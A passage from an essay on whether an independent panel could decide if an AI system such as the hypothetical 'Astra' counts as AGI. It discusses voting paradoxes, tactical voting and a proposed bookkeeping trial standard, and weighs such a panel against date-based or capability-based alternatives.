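A cleverer way of counting the votes wouldn't remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no method can guarantee a complete and logically consistent set of findings if it does all of the following:

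1. It works for every combination of opinions that the judges might hold, provided each judge is consistent.
2. It gives every judge's opinion the same weight.
3. It treats every proposition in the same way, so that two propositions with the same support get the same result.

A panel has to give up something on this list or accept an incomplete set of findings. If it votes on the conditions and derives the verdict from them, it gives up equal treatment of propositions. If it lets the chair decide when the votes conflict, it gives up equal weight. The panel could also require a larger majority. For three propositions, here that the system is broad, that it is reliable, and that it is both, List and Pettit give a threshold of more than two-thirds. That is all three judges on a panel of three, or seven on a panel of nine. In the example no proposition gets enough votes, so the panel would make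 no finding, which is consistent but not much use to companies waiting to learn whether a payment is due.

The contradiction can't arise if the number of judges is odd and they can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end and those who say no are all at the other. The majority then always agrees with the judge in the middle. This might happen if the judges differed only in how strict they were. But in the example, B doubts the system's reliability and C doubts its breadth, so neither is stricter than the other. A panel with seats for rival views is likely to have more disagreements of this kind, so it has more need of a rule for dealing with them.

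The panel has to adopt that rule before it votes. If the judges chose it afterwards, everyone would know which verdict each rule produced, so A would favour voting by condition, and B and C would favour voting on the verdict. Adopting the rule early does let the judges vote tactically. If the panel votes by condition, B can block a ruling that the system is AGI by voting that it isn't broad, even though she thinks it is. This would be harder if she had to publish her reasons.

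Voting on each condition separately is probably the better rule for a panel that has to explain its decision, because the losing side can see which finding to challenge. The rule would be easier to defend if it had been chosen before anyone knew which side it would help.

### A panel on Astra

A hypothetical panel of nine meets in September 2026 to consider Astra. Its members are competent, none has money in an AI company, and OpenAI gives them full access to the model.

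If the panel were asked only to decide whether Astra is AGI, it couldn't set a standard before seeing the results, because many of them were published with the model. A member who wants to require reliable office work already knows that Astra scored poorly on AutomationBench, and one who wants to require fast learning already knows its ARC-AGI-3 scores. The panel would also have to repeat many of the tests. For example, the 57.9 per cent that the AGI Society lists for Terminal-Bench 4.0 is OpenAI's own figure.

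The verdict would depend largely on the definition the panel chose. Astra easily meets Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, which they think the models of 2023 already met. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, the panel would need evidence that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and the published scores don't provide it. A member who agreed with Feser would vote no whatever the scores were, and one who agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor would say the question had no useful answer.

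If the panel ruled by five votes to four that Astra is AGI, Brockman could quote the majority and Marcus the dissent, and neither would have much reason to change his mind. Nobody's payments, licence or access to the model would depend on the result. In Cash and colleagues' terms, even a credible and fair ruling would have very little salience.

Now suppose a labour ministry has promised to open a retraining fund for bookkeepers once an AI system can do their job. In June, before Astra's release, it publishes a standard:

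- The system keeps the books of 200 small firms for three months, while qualified bookkeepers do the same for 200 similar firms.
- Supervisors check all the work without knowing who or what did it, and record each firm for which they have to step in.
- The system passes if supervisors step in no more often for its firms than for the bookkeepers' firms, and if it costs no more.
- The ruling applies to one version of the model with the memory and tools it had in the trial, and expires after a year.

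The panel then has to find out whether Astra meets this standard. Suppose Astra costs less than the bookkeepers, but supervisors have to step in for 31 of its firms and only 12 of theirs. The rates are 15.5 and 6 per cent, a gap of 9.5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 6 points. The panel can be fairly confident that Astra did worse than the bookkeepers and has failed the standard.

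If supervisors step in for only 17 of Astra's firms, the gap is 2.5 points and the margin of error is about 5. Astra may be slightly worse or slightly better than the bookkeepers, and the panel can't tell which. The ministry should therefore have written down in June which side an unclear result would favor. If it wanted to help bookkeepers early, it could let a system pass unless the trial showed it was worse. If it was more worried about opening the fund too soon, it could require the developer to show that the system was at least nearly as good, and specify how near.

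A judge who agreed with Feser could sign this ruling without making any claim about intelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have fewer objections because the work is for real clients. OpenAI might argue that a different harness would have helped Astra, but it had the chance to raise this in June and could enter an improved version later. Bookkeepers who thought the supervisors had been too lenient could criticise the trial in detail, since it would be published.

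The narrower question has drawbacks. A three-month trial that began with Astra's release on 3 September wouldn't end until early December, and by then OpenAI or a rival might have a better model. The trial would also show very little about whether Astra could do a nurse's job or a lawyer's. A ministry that wanted to know about 50 occupations would need about 50 trials, and would still have to decide how many passes counted as "most" work.

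### Whether anyone needs such a body

A panel can't make people agree about what intelligence is, but people often need a decision before they agree. A court can decide what counts as torture under a particular law while philosophers still argue about the word, and a runner who is sure he was safe still leaves the field when the umpire calls him out. A sceptic could object that no body can settle a contested concept, and that objection holds against a panel that exists only to say whether systems are AGI, because the contested question is all it has to decide.

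Some people might worry that an official verdict would close a question that should stay open. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a legitimate institution must help people challenge its standards and even its goals. A panel could do this by publishing dissents, hearing new evidence and letting its rulings expire.

Those safeguards might not be enough. Newspapers would probably put the verdict in the headline and the dissent near the end, if they mentioned it at all. Cash and colleagues observe that people are more likely to find information credible when others already do, so a narrow ruling that Astra was AGI could become something "everyone knows" well before the panel reconsidered it. Researchers might then have less reason to ask what the panel had meant by "AGI", which would strengthen the illusion of consensus that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe. The panel could reduce this risk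 by leaving the word "AGI" out of its rulings and describing what the system did.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody needs an AGI arbiter if decisions can depend on specific capabilities or on dates. Microsoft and OpenAI replaced their panel with a date and a cap on payments. OpenAI restricted access to Astra because of what it could do to computer systems, without deciding whether it was AGI. Judge Gonzalez Rogers didn't need a ruling on AGI for Musk's trial either. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to The Information. Buchanan and Keohane's standard supports the objection, since they doubt an institution's legitimacy if a feasible alternative would provide much greater benefits.

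Dates and capability thresholds also have weaknesses. A date is easy to apply because nobody has to examine the system, but it can be badly wrong for the same reason. A retraining fund that opens in 2030 is little help to a bookkeeper who loses her job in 2027. A capability threshold is tied more closely to what a system can do, but somebody has to determine whether the system has crossed it. An independent body would do this better than the developer. It would need nearly everything in the table above, including competent judges with no stake in the result and a standard fixed in advance, but it wouldn't have to decide whether Astra was AGI.

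Some commitments already use the term "artificial general intelligence", including those in OpenAI's charter, some government strategies and many bets. The people who made them can rewrite them or ask a panel to apply the definition they chose. Before a panel could apply OpenAI's definition, the company would have to explain what "most" means in it.
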